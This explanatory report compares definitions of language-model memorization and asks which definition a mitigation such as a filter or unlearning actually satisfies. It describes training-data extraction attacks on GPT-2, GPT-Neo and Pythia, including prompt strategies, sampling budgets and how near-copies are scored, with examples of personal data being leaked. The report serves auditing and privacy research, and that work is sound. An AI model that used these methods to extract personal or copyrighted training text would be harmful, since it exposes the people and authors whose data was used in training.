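# Definitions of memorization in language models, and which one a mitigation satisfies

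## What it means for a language model to memorize a text

A language model memorizes a text when it holds information about that specific text because the text was in its training data. Much of what a model learns from a document is general, such as grammar, the usual structure of a news story, and facts repeated in many other documents. Memorization is the part specific to that document, and in the clearest cases the model can reproduce the document word for word. Researchers can't observe memorization directly, so they infer it from the model's behavior, using several tests that can give different results for the same model. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) found no universally accepted definition. The choice of test matters most when a developer claims to have reduced memorization, because the evidence supports that claim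 only under the test used.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Harry" it may give "Potter" most of the probability and "Truman" a little. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions of the training texts. To generate a passage, a program gives the model a prompt, uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it, and repeats.

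The rule for picking each token is separate from the model's weights. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt gives the same output every time unless a change in numerical precision or another runtime difference alters which token ranks first. Two audits should therefore use the same setup. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different text on every run. The chance that sampling produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 50-token passage comes out complete in about 61 percent of runs if each token has a probability of 0.99, but in only half a percent if each has a probability of 0.9.

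A memorized passage appears as a sharp peak in these probabilities. In an extreme case described in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Deterministic decoding then produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a 99.2 percent match on simple similarity measures. Most of the differences were formatting and American spellings, since the reference text was the British edition.

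The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data. The model wrote plausible prose that was not Kadrey's, but it named the hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt. The model could have learned that name from the novel or from reviews of it, and the output alone is not enough to tell which. The failure also does not show that the model holds none of the novel's text, since another prompt might have worked.

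Language models train first on web pages, books and similar documents, which is called pretraining, and in later stages on example conversations and human ratings. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of memorization, that developers may take data for the later stages from users' conversations, which can contain medical details or a company's code.

Much of the pretraining material also appears more than once, for example when many websites carry the same news agency story. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, list such duplicates among the main causes of memorization. Duplicates also make it harder to say whether a text was in the training data. A copy that differs by a comma exposes the model to the same content, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count a text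 as a training text if the data contain anything within a chosen distance of it. By this definition, a developer who deletes one copy but leaves a near-copy has not removed the text.

Most tests split a training passage into a prefix, which the evaluator gives the model as the prompt, and a suffix, which is the continuation the evaluator looks for in the output. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an invented line, "My phone number is 555-6789", in which the first four words are the prefix and the number is the suffix. Real tests mostly use 50 tokens for each part.

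### Disclosure and copying

One of the two harms that drive most of the work on memorization is the disclosure of personal data. Satvaty and colleagues report experiments by Kim and colleagues in which carefully built prompts extracted personal information from Meta's OPT family of models. The prompts extracted email addresses and phone numbers at higher rates than postal addresses. A model can also leak personal data without copying a sentence. If the training data contain John Smith's phone number, 012345678, and the model writes a new sentence about somebody calling John Smith on that number, the harm is the same as if it had copied the original sentence.

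The other harm is the copying of protected text, or of any text without attribution. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reprints one of the newspaper's examples, which compares output from GPT-4 with a *Times* investigation of New York's taxi medallions. The two texts match for several paragraphs, with scattered differences. The output changes "its signature yellow cabs" to "its yellow cabs" and "fund priorities" to "fund key initiatives", and it omits a short paragraph about the city's revenue.

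These cases call for different tests. The article is long, and the plaintiff is trying to protect its wording. The wording of the phone number hardly matters, and the number is so short that a test requiring fifty matching tokens would miss it.

### Four questions behind every definition

Before calling a text memorized, an evaluator has to decide who writes the prompt and what that person knows, how closely the output must match the text, what to compare the result with, and how many attempts to allow. Cooper and colleagues similarly divide an extraction procedure into a model, a decoding policy, a rule for choosing prompts, a score, and a final check of whether the score is high enough.

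OpenAI responded that the *Times*'s examples came from misuse, not typical activity. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by saying that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length to binary and then to English, you can find any article you like in it. His serious point is that a prompt can contain the answer, since a capable chatbot will repeat a passage when asked. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an openly documented model, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 comparable passages from outside it. The model repeated both sets at equal rates, so this kind of prompt can't show whether a model has memorized a passage.

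The toothpick comparison does not fit the *Times* examples well, though. A prefix of a sentence or a few paragraphs does not contain the hundreds of words that follow it in the article, so Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that those words must be in the model. It is still an open question how much knowledge a definition should assume the person prompting has. An evaluator with the training data can use the true prefix, an outsider has to guess or search for it, and an ordinary user may get a copy of the text without wanting it.

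**How close the output must be.** The strictest rule requires every token to match in order, which excludes any stretch of the taxi article with a changed word. A looser rule allows anything within a stated distance of the training text. An evaluator concerned with privacy can use an even looser rule, ignoring the wording and checking only whether the right name appears with the right number. Each looser rule catches more leaks but also includes more text that merely resembles the original.

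Many tests for memorization only compare the model's output with the training text. These tests assume that a model that had never seen the text would not have produced it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) states this assumption explicitly and finds it reasonable for long, complex strings but doubtful for short or simple ones.

Cooper and colleagues show that an earlier test for memorization can succeed on text the model never saw. The test searches for an optimized prompt that elicits a target sentence, and counts a success when the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it succeeds on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. It also succeeds on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's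 line, but the test's success does not establish that. The evaluator needs a baseline, which can be either a matched control (a text of similar source, length and style that was not in the training data) or a model trained without the tested text.

Whether a text counts as memorized can depend on how many attempts the definition allows. Suppose a suffix has fifty tokens, and the model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.99 each. At the remaining position, the true token gets 0.4 and another token gets 0.5. Greedy decoding always picks the other token, so it never produces the suffix. Sampling produces the suffix in about one run in four, so ten samples have a 94 percent chance of including it at least once. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) count a text as memorized if *n* samples from its prefix contain the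 true continuation at least once with probability *p* or more. A developer who reports one greedy output per passage has implicitly set *n* to one.

Memorization has four main definitions. A text is discoverably memorized if the model reproduces its suffix when an evaluator who has the training data prompts it with the true prefix. A text is extractably memorized if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model emit it. Approximate memorization counts an output as a copy if it is within a stated distance of the training text. Counterfactual memorization is the expected difference in performance on a text between models trained with it and models trained without it.

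| Definition | Prompt | Closeness | Comparison | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverable | True prefix | Usually exact | The training suffix; controls are optional | Usually one greedy output |
| Extractable | Whatever an outsider can construct | Usually exact | The training data, or a substitute if they are secret | As many as the outsider can afford |
| Approximate | Either of the above | Within a stated distance | The training text; controls are optional | One or many |
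| Counterfactual | The text itself, token by token | No copy needed | Models trained without the text | No repeated sampling, but many training runs |

Approximate memorization specifies only how closely the output must match the text, so an evaluator can combine it with either kind of prompt. The meaning of "extractable" varies between the original papers. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if greedy decoding produces it from its true prefix, which is discoverable memorization in this report's terms. Cooper and colleagues propose a much narrower sense, in which a comparison with matched controls must support the claim of memorization and the text must be nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries.

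### Training procedure, weights, decoding rule and service

Saying that "the model" memorized a text is imprecise, because definitions of memorization apply to different things. A training procedure consists of the data, the architecture and the algorithm, and each run produces one set of weights. The weights and a decoding rule together produce text. A company then builds the two into a service such as ChatGPT, which may also process the prompt and filter the output.

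Counterfactual memorization is a property of the training procedure. As Hartmann and colleagues observe, it describes how strongly an architecture memorizes texts on average over several training runs, not what any specific model has memorized. Discoverable memorization, in its usual form, is a property of a set of weights combined with greedy decoding, so the result can change with the decoding rule even when the weights stay the same. Extractable memorization depends on what an outsider can access, which is the service for a closed commercial product and the weights themselves for an open-weight model. An outsider who has the weights can run them with any decoding rule and without a filter.

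Memorization is hardest to assess in the weights. Hartmann and colleagues consider it infeasible to evaluate a definition that counts everything stored in the weights as memorized, since that would require working out everything the model has learned. Prompting tests find only what known methods can extract, so they tend to underestimate memorization. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that the weights contain memorized text than a low score is that they don't.

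A mitigation acts on the training procedure, the weights, or the service built on them, and it can affect later stages but not earlier ones. Removing duplicates from the training data and retraining changes the weights, and may change everything built on them. Editing the weights may change the service but not the training procedure, and adding a filter changes only the service.

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing a text's influence from a model's parameters from suppressing information in its outputs. They warn that people who treat the two as interchangeable misjudge what a method can achieve. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", likewise classifies filters as control over a deployed system, because they leave the learned information in the parameters.

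Suppose a company finds that its service completes 40 of 100 test passages from a newspaper archive exactly, and installs a filter that blocks exact copies of those passages. An evaluator who repeats the test through the service now counts zero, but an engineer who runs it on the weights, without the filter, still counts 40. Counterfactual memorization is also unchanged, because the training procedure is the same. If the service returns one of the passages with a few words missing, the filter lets it through, but it still counts as a copy under a test for approximate memorization.

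## Testing with prompts: discoverable and extractable memorization

The terms "discoverable" and "extractable" grew out of an attack on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 without its training data, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tried to recover parts of that text by querying the model. They generated 600,000 passages, some from an empty prompt and some from short snippets of web text, and then looked for copies of the training data among them. The probability GPT-2 gave a passage did not reliably identify copies, because the model also gave high probability to repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over. One of their better measures compared this probability with how much zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, could shrink the passage. Repetitive text compresses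 well, so a passage that GPT-2 predicted easily but zlib could hardly shrink was likely to be a copy.

The team used six measures to pick 1,800 candidates, searched the web for each one, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They found 604 memorized passages, 16 of which contained private individuals' contact details.

Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if the model gives it as the most likely continuation of some prefix. This covers a good deal of harmless text. GPT-2 could reproduce the MIT License, a standard software licence that occurs thousands of times in its training data, and it completed a San Francisco street address with a correct zip code. The team therefore calls a string *k-eidetic memorized* if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* training examples. An example here is a whole web page, so a phone number that occurs five times on one page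 still has *k* = 1. The smaller *k* is, the more likely the model has memorized something it should not have.

An attack like this shows that memorization exists, but finding 604 passages gives little indication of how much of it there is. Two years later, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* used the training data as prompts. The paper calls a string "extractable with *k* tokens of context" if it follows a *k*-token prefix somewhere in the training data and greedy decoding from that prefix reproduces it. Here *k* is the length of the prompt, not the number of documents. "Extractable" has also changed meaning, since only someone who has the training data can run this test.

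In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) called memorization extractable if an outsider can get the text out of the model, and discoverable if the model produces the text when prompted with its true prefix.

| Term as published | Source | Who writes the prompt | Current name |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-eidetic memorized | Carlini and colleagues | Anyone | Extractable, with a limit on how many documents hold the text |
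| Extractable with *k* tokens of context | *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* | An evaluator with the training data | Discoverable |
| Extractably memorized | Nasr and colleagues | An outsider | Extractable |
| Discoverably memorized | Nasr and colleagues | An evaluator with the training data | Discoverable |

Some papers still use the older terminology. Xiong and colleagues list "*k*-extractable" memorization, which uses the true prefix, as a stricter form of extractable memorization, and *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) also classifies it as extractable. Satvaty and colleagues rename it "*k*-discoverable" to avoid confusion. When a developer announces a lower "extraction rate", the number usually comes from a test with true prefixes, so it doesn't directly measure what an outsider could extract.

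### Running the standard test

*PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a framework for privacy audits, calls discoverable extraction the most widely used way to measure memorization in industry and academia. The usual version has five steps.

1. Draw a sample of passages from the training data.
2. Split each passage into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of the next 50.
3. Give the model the prefix and generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
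4. Compare the output with the suffix, and count a success only if all 50 tokens match in order.
5. Divide the successes by the number of passages tested.

The test needs only one generation per passage, but training sets are so large that nobody runs it on a whole one. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* estimates that testing all of the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text used to train several open models, would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor. The paper's experiments instead used samples of about 50,000 passages, which took a few hours.

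The measured rate depends heavily on how the evaluator draws that sample. A uniform random sample estimates how much of the training data the model reproduces, but it contains very few heavily duplicated passages. A sample weighted towards duplicates measures how often the model reproduces those passages, and it gives a much higher rate. Two rates are comparable only if their samples were drawn in the same way. If the rates before and after a mitigation come from differently drawn samples, the mitigation can look better or worse than it is.

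The suffix has to be long enough that a model is unlikely to produce it by ordinary prediction. Nasr and colleagues looked at news articles written after the release of their largest training datasets and found no overlap with the datasets longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled this to 50 tokens to be safe. Short suffixes are much less reliable. Cooper and colleagues found that, with 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B reproduced Wikipedia passages from after its training cutoff about a quarter as often as passages from its training data. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models built for research, used 32 tokens for both prefix and suffix, so their rates aren't directly comparable to results from the 50-token test.

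The standard test also misses some copied text because it requires the output to match one particular suffix. The opening of a software licence, for example, may be followed by several different texts in the training data, but only the one in the sample counts as a match. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that, for passages with 100 copies in the Pile, 15.8 percent of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6 percent occurred somewhere in the training data. Searching all the training data takes much more computation, so the main experiments did not do it.

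### Model size, duplicates and prefix length

The same experiments, from 2022, established three patterns that later work on mitigations assumes. The experiments used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and are very small by current standards.

Larger models completed more suffixes, with each tenfold increase in size adding about 19 percentage points to the rate on the duplicate-weighted sample. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so the researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. A GPT-2 model completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent, a difference too large for better general prediction to explain.

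Duplicates raised the rate too, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. The models only occasionally completed passages that had few copies. Longer prefixes raised the rate just as clearly. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the passages from a 50-token prefix and 65 percent from a 450-token prefix. The weights were the same in both cases, so a test using only the shorter prefix would have missed about half of the memorized passages that the longer one revealed.

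These percentages are high because the sample contains many duplicates. In a uniform sample, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token passage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 2 percent for the largest GPT-2. The researchers estimated from these results that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile.

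The pattern for model size held in other model families, but the pattern for duplicates was less regular. Google's T5 models, which learn to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. Most passages in the first group were largely whitespace, which is easy to predict. Meta's OPT models, whose training data overlap with the Pile but had been deduplicated, memorized far less overall. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. The researchers could not tell whether careful data preparation or a different mix of data was responsible. Size therefore predicts memorization much better within a family than between families.

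Prefix length is the factor to watch when auditing a mitigation, because the evaluator chooses it. If a developer reports a low extraction rate at 50 tokens, the mitigation may have removed the memorized passages, or it may only have made extracting them require a longer prompt. Repeating the test with several hundred tokens helps distinguish the two. A company could also make extraction harder for users of its service by limiting prompt length, but anyone with the weights could still use a prompt of any length.

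### What an outsider can get

By 2023, published results on memorization differed widely. Tests with true prefixes suggested that many models memorize around 1 percent of their training data, while the attack on GPT-2 had confirmed about 600 passages. Nasr and colleagues considered two explanations. True prefixes might be far better prompts than anything an outsider can write, or outsiders' prompts might already have produced plenty of training text, most of which researchers failed to recognize when checking outputs by hand.

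To find out, they repeated the attack on nine open models whose training data were public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from it, and searched its training data for every run of 50 tokens in the output. The attack itself did not use the training data. The search used a suffix array, an index of every position in a dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, which lets a program look up a string without reading the whole dataset.

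The attack had been working much better than previously known. Each model produced between several hundred thousand and several million different 50-token strings from its training data. Failure to recognize copies explained most of the gap, but not all. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, the team could compare the strings it extracted with a list of passages that several of its members had already tested with true prefixes for *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*.

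| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted by the attack | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extracted by the attack | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack recovered about 36 percent of the discoverable passages after generating several hundred billion tokens. It also recovered 618 passages that the test with true prefixes had missed, about a quarter of everything it extracted from this list. Because 30 percent of the list is discoverable, it can't be a random sample of the Pile, and the proportions may be different for text with fewer duplicates.

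Results from such attacks often come as a share of the model's output. In the billion-token run, 0.22 percent of the tokens from this GPT-Neo model belonged to a 50-token copy. The estimate that the model memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile is a share of the training data, so the two figures are not comparable. A model that recited one licence thousands of times would have a high share of copied output while revealing almost nothing, so Nasr and colleagues also count how many different copied strings the model produces.

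### Why the two rates are only rough bounds

Nasr and colleagues describe discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what an adversary can extract. An adversary will rarely find a better prompt than the text that preceded a passage in the training data, so they probably won't extract a passage that this prefix fails to elicit. The comparison on GPT-Neo supports this as a tendency, since twice as many passages were discoverable as extractable. The bound is loose because most adversaries don't have the prefix, and it can also be exceeded, since the attack extracted 618 passages that the discoverability test missed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the test missed them because it used greedy decoding, which checks only one output per prefix, whereas the attack drew a huge number of samples. The result also depends on prefix length. A rate measured with 50-token prefixes can't be an upper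 bound on memorization when 450-token prefixes reveal twice as much.

An attack gives a lower bound on how much training text can be extracted from a model. Each confirmed copy proves that the model can output that text, but a better attack or more queries may find more. A billion tokens from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model contained about 590,000 different memorized strings, and 500 times as much output contained over 30 million. The number of queries can also change which model appears to leak more. The smaller Pythia 1.4B initially produced more distinct training text than GPT-Neo, but it began repeating itself sooner, and with enough queries GPT-Neo overtook it.

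The lower bound also depends on the copies being real. A model can produce a list of consecutive numbers by prediction, without having memorized it, so Nasr and colleagues discarded strings with very little variety. When the training data are secret, researchers have to check outputs against a substitute, such as a large collection of web pages. Memorized text that is missing from the collection goes uncounted, so the result is still a lower bound. Loose matching, however, can count text that the training data do not contain in that exact form. In the GPT-2 attack, for example, OpenAI accepted a passage if all its three-word fragments occurred close together in the training data.

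A drop in a lower bound is weak evidence that a mitigation worked. Suppose an attack extracts 600 passages from the original model and 20 from the mitigated one. The mitigated model may have memorized less training text, or the attack may just work less well on it, as happened with ChatGPT, which seemed to leak almost nothing until the researchers changed their prompts. The discoverable test is better for a before-and-after comparison because it checks the same passages with the same prompts. But it looks at only one output for each prompt, which probably caused those 618 omissions.

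### Scoring a passage by its probability

Many services sample their outputs, and users can ask again. Hayes and colleagues, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replace the yes or no of the greedy test with a probability. Let *p* be the chance that one sample from the true prefix reproduces the whole suffix. (Their own symbol for this is *p* with a subscript *z*, and they use a plain *p* for the chance of success over several attempts.) It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the text before it:

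*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

The evaluator can compute this probability without generating any text. She feeds the model the prefix followed by the true suffix, reads off the probability it assigns to each true token, and multiplies the fifty probabilities. This takes no more computation than the greedy test. If the service uses top-40 sampling, which picks only among the 40 most probable tokens, she first sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.

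One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one copy is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has probability *p* of producing a copy, an attacker needs *n* ≥ log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*) attempts to get at least one copy with probability *q*. Hayes and colleagues tested the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages, drawing 1,000 samples for each from Pythia 6.9B, and the predicted and observed frequencies agreed.

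A mitigation can pass the greedy test while changing very little, as a suffix with one weak token shows. As in the earlier example, 49 of the 50 true tokens have a probability of 0.99 each. At the remaining position, the true token starts at 0.55 and the next most likely token at 0.40. The developer applies a mitigation that moves 0.10 of probability from the true token to the other one.

| | Before | After |
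|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true token | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability of its closest rival | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Greedy test | Copy | No copy |
| *p*, the chance of a copy in one sample | 0.336 | 0.275 |
| Chance of at least one copy in ten samples | 98% | 96% |

The passage drops out of the greedy count, but someone who draws ten samples will still almost certainly get a copy. If every memorized passage in the sample changed like this one, the developer could report that discoverable memorization had fallen to zero. To reduce the chance of getting a copy in ten samples to below 1 percent, the mitigation would have to lower that one token's probability to about 0.0016.

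The pattern occurs in real models. In one passage from the Pile, Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia 12B ranked the true token first at every position of the suffix except the thirty-seventh, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding diverged from the passage at that point, but top-40 sampling had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the full suffix. In another passage, about a Japanese handball player who competed at the 1988 Olympics, greedy decoding wrote 1984 and so failed the test, while sampling produced the correct text 9 percent of the time. A test that allows near-verbatim matches would have counted the greedy output as well.

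The greedy test can miss most of the passages that sampling can extract. On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, company correspondence included in the Pile, the greedy rate for Pythia 2.8B was 1.3 percent. With top-40 sampling and no practical limit on attempts, the rate reached 9.04 percent. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07 and 16.07 percent, so the greedy test missed more passages in the larger model. The choice of test can also change which model appears to memorize more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of attempts tested. A developer who compares two mitigated models by their greedy rates could therefore choose the one that leaks more training data under sampling.

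Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If an evaluator counts a passage only when a copy is almost certain to appear (*q* = 0.999), it takes about 170 attempts per passage for Pythia 2.8B's sampled rate to match its greedy rate. Even at *q* = 0.5, it takes about 17. A user who prompts a service that samples its outputs only once or twice will therefore see fewer copies than the greedy rate suggests.

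Hayes and colleagues leave the choice of *n* and *q* to the evaluator, because suitable values depend on the harm. A stock phrase that turns up once in a thousand attempts hardly matters, but a credit card number might, since a thief can test each candidate elsewhere and needs to be right only once. For a service, a limit on the number of queries gives a natural value for *n*. With open weights, only the attacker's computing resources limit the number of attempts.

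When *n* is very large, a model might eventually produce almost anything. The same team tested this with 10,000 emails that Pythia had not trained on. At *q* = 0.9 and 500,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce 0.3 percent of the unseen suffixes, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron ones. The comparison is loose because the unseen emails came from a spam dataset, which may be harder or easier to predict than office correspondence, but it suggests that chance accounts for only a small part of the Enron rate.

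The formula also shows when a probability is too small to matter to an attacker. For a passage with *p* = 10⁻²¹, Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 95 percent chance of generating it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ samples. At a thousand queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a passage can still count as memorized when compared with unseen text, which is why their narrower definition of "extractable" includes a query budget. Under top-40 sampling, *p* is exactly zero if any token of the passage ranks below fortieth, so no number of attempts will generate it, although the same weights may do so under unrestricted sampling.

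*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the calculation to diffusion models, which fill in a text over a series of steps, not necessarily from left to right. It multiplies together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills that token in.

Probabilistic extraction removes the dependence on a single output, but it still uses one prompt. A mitigation can lower *p* for the true 50-token prefix and leave it high for a longer prefix or an unrelated prompt. Trying more prompts is an obvious remedy, but it can also produce more false positives. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a workshop paper, reports that stronger extraction attacks often find more memorized text but also tend to flag more text that the model did not memorize. At a fixed false-positive rate, some of the attacks that used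 the most compute found less memorized text than simple ones.

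## Counting inexact copies: approximate memorization

If a model reproduces a whole page with one comma missing, the standard test records no copy, although any reader would see one. To test for approximate memorization, which some papers call near-verbatim memorization, the evaluator chooses a distance, which is a rule for measuring how far apart two texts are, and a tolerance *ε*, which is the largest distance that still counts as a copy. If *g* is the output and *s* is the true suffix, the passage counts as memorized when

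dist(*g*, *s*) ≤ *ε*

Setting *ε* to zero gives the exact test. Some measures score similarity instead of distance, in which case the output counts as a copy if its score is above a threshold.

### Four ways to compare two texts

Hamming distance is the number of positions where the two texts have different tokens. Levenshtein distance, usually called edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

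BLEU is a similarity score from machine translation research. It calculates the share of the output's single tokens that also occur in the true suffix, then does the same for pairs, triples and runs of four. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty for short outputs. Identical texts score 1. Embedding similarity uses a second model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the two lists. Such models learn to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

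An invented sentence shows how these measures differ: "On Monday the bank moved her account to the Leeds branch without asking." It has 14 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The table compares it with four possible outputs, each cut off after 14 tokens, as in a test with a fixed suffix length. The last column gives only the usual result because the exact number depends on the embedding model.

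| Output | Hamming distance | Edit distance | BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comma added after "Monday" | 12 | 2 | 0.81 | Very high |
| "transferred" instead of "moved" | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | Very high |
| "York" instead of "Leeds" | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | High |
| "Her account went to Leeds on Monday, and the bank never asked." | 13 | 13 | 0 | High |

The comma pushes every later token one place to the right, so the Hamming distance is almost as large as it would be for a different text. The edit distance is only two, with one insertion for the comma and one deletion for the full stop that no longer fits. With the synonym, the output matches the original on 13 of 14 single tokens, 11 of 13 pairs, 9 of 12 triples and 7 of 11 runs of four. The BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of these fractions, which is 0.78. The paraphrase has no run of three tokens in common with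 the original, so its BLEU score is zero.

The output with "York" gets the one private fact in the sentence wrong, yet the first three measures give it the same score as an output with a harmless synonym. They treat all tokens alike, so a phone number with a wrong digit also counts as a near-copy. The paraphrase reveals the day, the bank's action and the branch, but only embedding similarity registers it. An evaluator can use edit distance or BLEU to protect wording, but has to check separately whether the output reveals a protected fact.

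The number of edits also depends on the unit. If the evaluator counts tokens over the full sentence, the comma and the synonym each require one edit. In characters, the comma is still one edit, but changing "moved" to "transferred" takes nine. A tolerance therefore can't be interpreted without its unit and the length of the text.

BLEU also depends on where the changes are. In a 50-token suffix, five substitutions in a row give a score of about 0.86, while five spread evenly through the text give 0.73, although the edit distance is five in both cases. The spread-out substitutions lower the score more because each one breaks a different set of pairs, triples and runs of four tokens.

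### Setting the threshold

The best-known threshold for BLEU comes from Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*. They had built MemFree, a decoding rule that blocks exact copies, and needed a way to count the inexact copies that got past it. They called a passage approximately memorized if the output had a BLEU score above 0.75 against the true continuation. They also measured character-level edit distance, but set the threshold on BLEU because language researchers find it easier to interpret.

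They chose the threshold by reading examples. In one near the threshold, scoring 0.79, the model reproduced most of the chorus of "Moves Like Jagger" but wrote "I've got" where the training text had "I got". In another, scoring 0.76, it copied the opening of a copyright licence, left out a definition in brackets and then moved on to a different sentence. Every example they read above 0.75 was unmistakably memorized, and so were some below it.

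Ippolito and colleagues repeated the experiment from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using this threshold instead of an exact match. No filter or other defense was running. The looser test found up to twice as many memorized passages. Where the count doubled, a filter for exact matches would have missed half of the copies, even though nobody had altered the prompts to get around it.

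The paper is somewhat inconsistent about how reliable these counts are. Its appendix says the high threshold gives a reliable lower bound, while the main text says the definition may count too much as well as too little. The main text seems right, because a person might not regard every output above 0.75 as a copy, and BLEU doesn't measure whether a model that had never seen the passage would have written something just as similar. The measure also misses copies that a person would recognize, such as a computer program reproduced with only its variable names translated into French.

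Adding a rule for translated names would catch that case, but not the next kind of rewriting. Ippolito and colleagues expect new rules to keep prompting new ways around them. They also note that English prose and computer code need different standards. They point to plagiarism detection as a source of better methods, since its tools already look for shuffled words and paraphrases.

Many evaluators use edit distance instead. Google's report on its Gemma 3 models counts an output as approximate memorization if it is within a 10 percent edit distance of the training text, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026). If edits are counted in tokens, this allows up to five in a 50-token suffix. That limit is close to the BLEU threshold when the changes are spread out, since four separate substitutions give a BLEU score of 0.79 and five give 0.73. It is stricter than the BLEU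 threshold when the changes are clustered.

No tolerance is correct for every purpose, so a developer can choose one that makes its results look better. The evaluator should fix the distance measure and the tolerance before seeing any results, and use the same ones before and after the mitigation. Reporting the rate at several tolerances also helps. If a mitigation lowers the rate at zero edits but leaves it almost unchanged at five edits, it has mostly altered details in the copies.

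### The chance of sampling a near-copy

A greedy test with a tolerance still looks at only one output per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, combine a tolerance with the probabilistic scoring of Hayes and colleagues. They define the near-verbatim extraction probability as the chance that one sample from the true prefix lies within the tolerance of the true suffix:

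*p*<sub>*ε*</sub> = Σ Pr(*v* | prefix), summed over every text *v* with dist(*v*, *s*) ≤ *ε*

When *ε* = 0, the sum is just the probability of the exact suffix. They count a passage as extractable if the total is at least 0.001, or one near-copy per thousand samples on average.

In one of their examples, they prompted Llama 1 13B with a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact suffix has a probability of 0.143, so the model generates it about once in seven samples. The greedy output is a slightly different version with a probability of 0.148, so the standard test does not count the passage as memorized. A third version has a probability of 0.067. These three versions total 0.358, and the other near-copies they found bring the total to 0.716. Sampling from this prefix therefore produces the passage, exactly or nearly, at least five times in seven.

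Computing the full sum is infeasible because there are far too many near-copies. With Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two positions, and the main experiments allow up to five edits. Almost all of these texts are nonsense with practically no probability, but a program that went through the list would still have to score each one.

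An evaluator can sample outputs instead, but this also takes a lot of computation. If the near-copies have a total probability of 0.01, the evaluator needs about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Reliably estimating a probability near 0.001 takes around 100,000 samples per passage, so an audit of 10,000 passages would need a billion samples.

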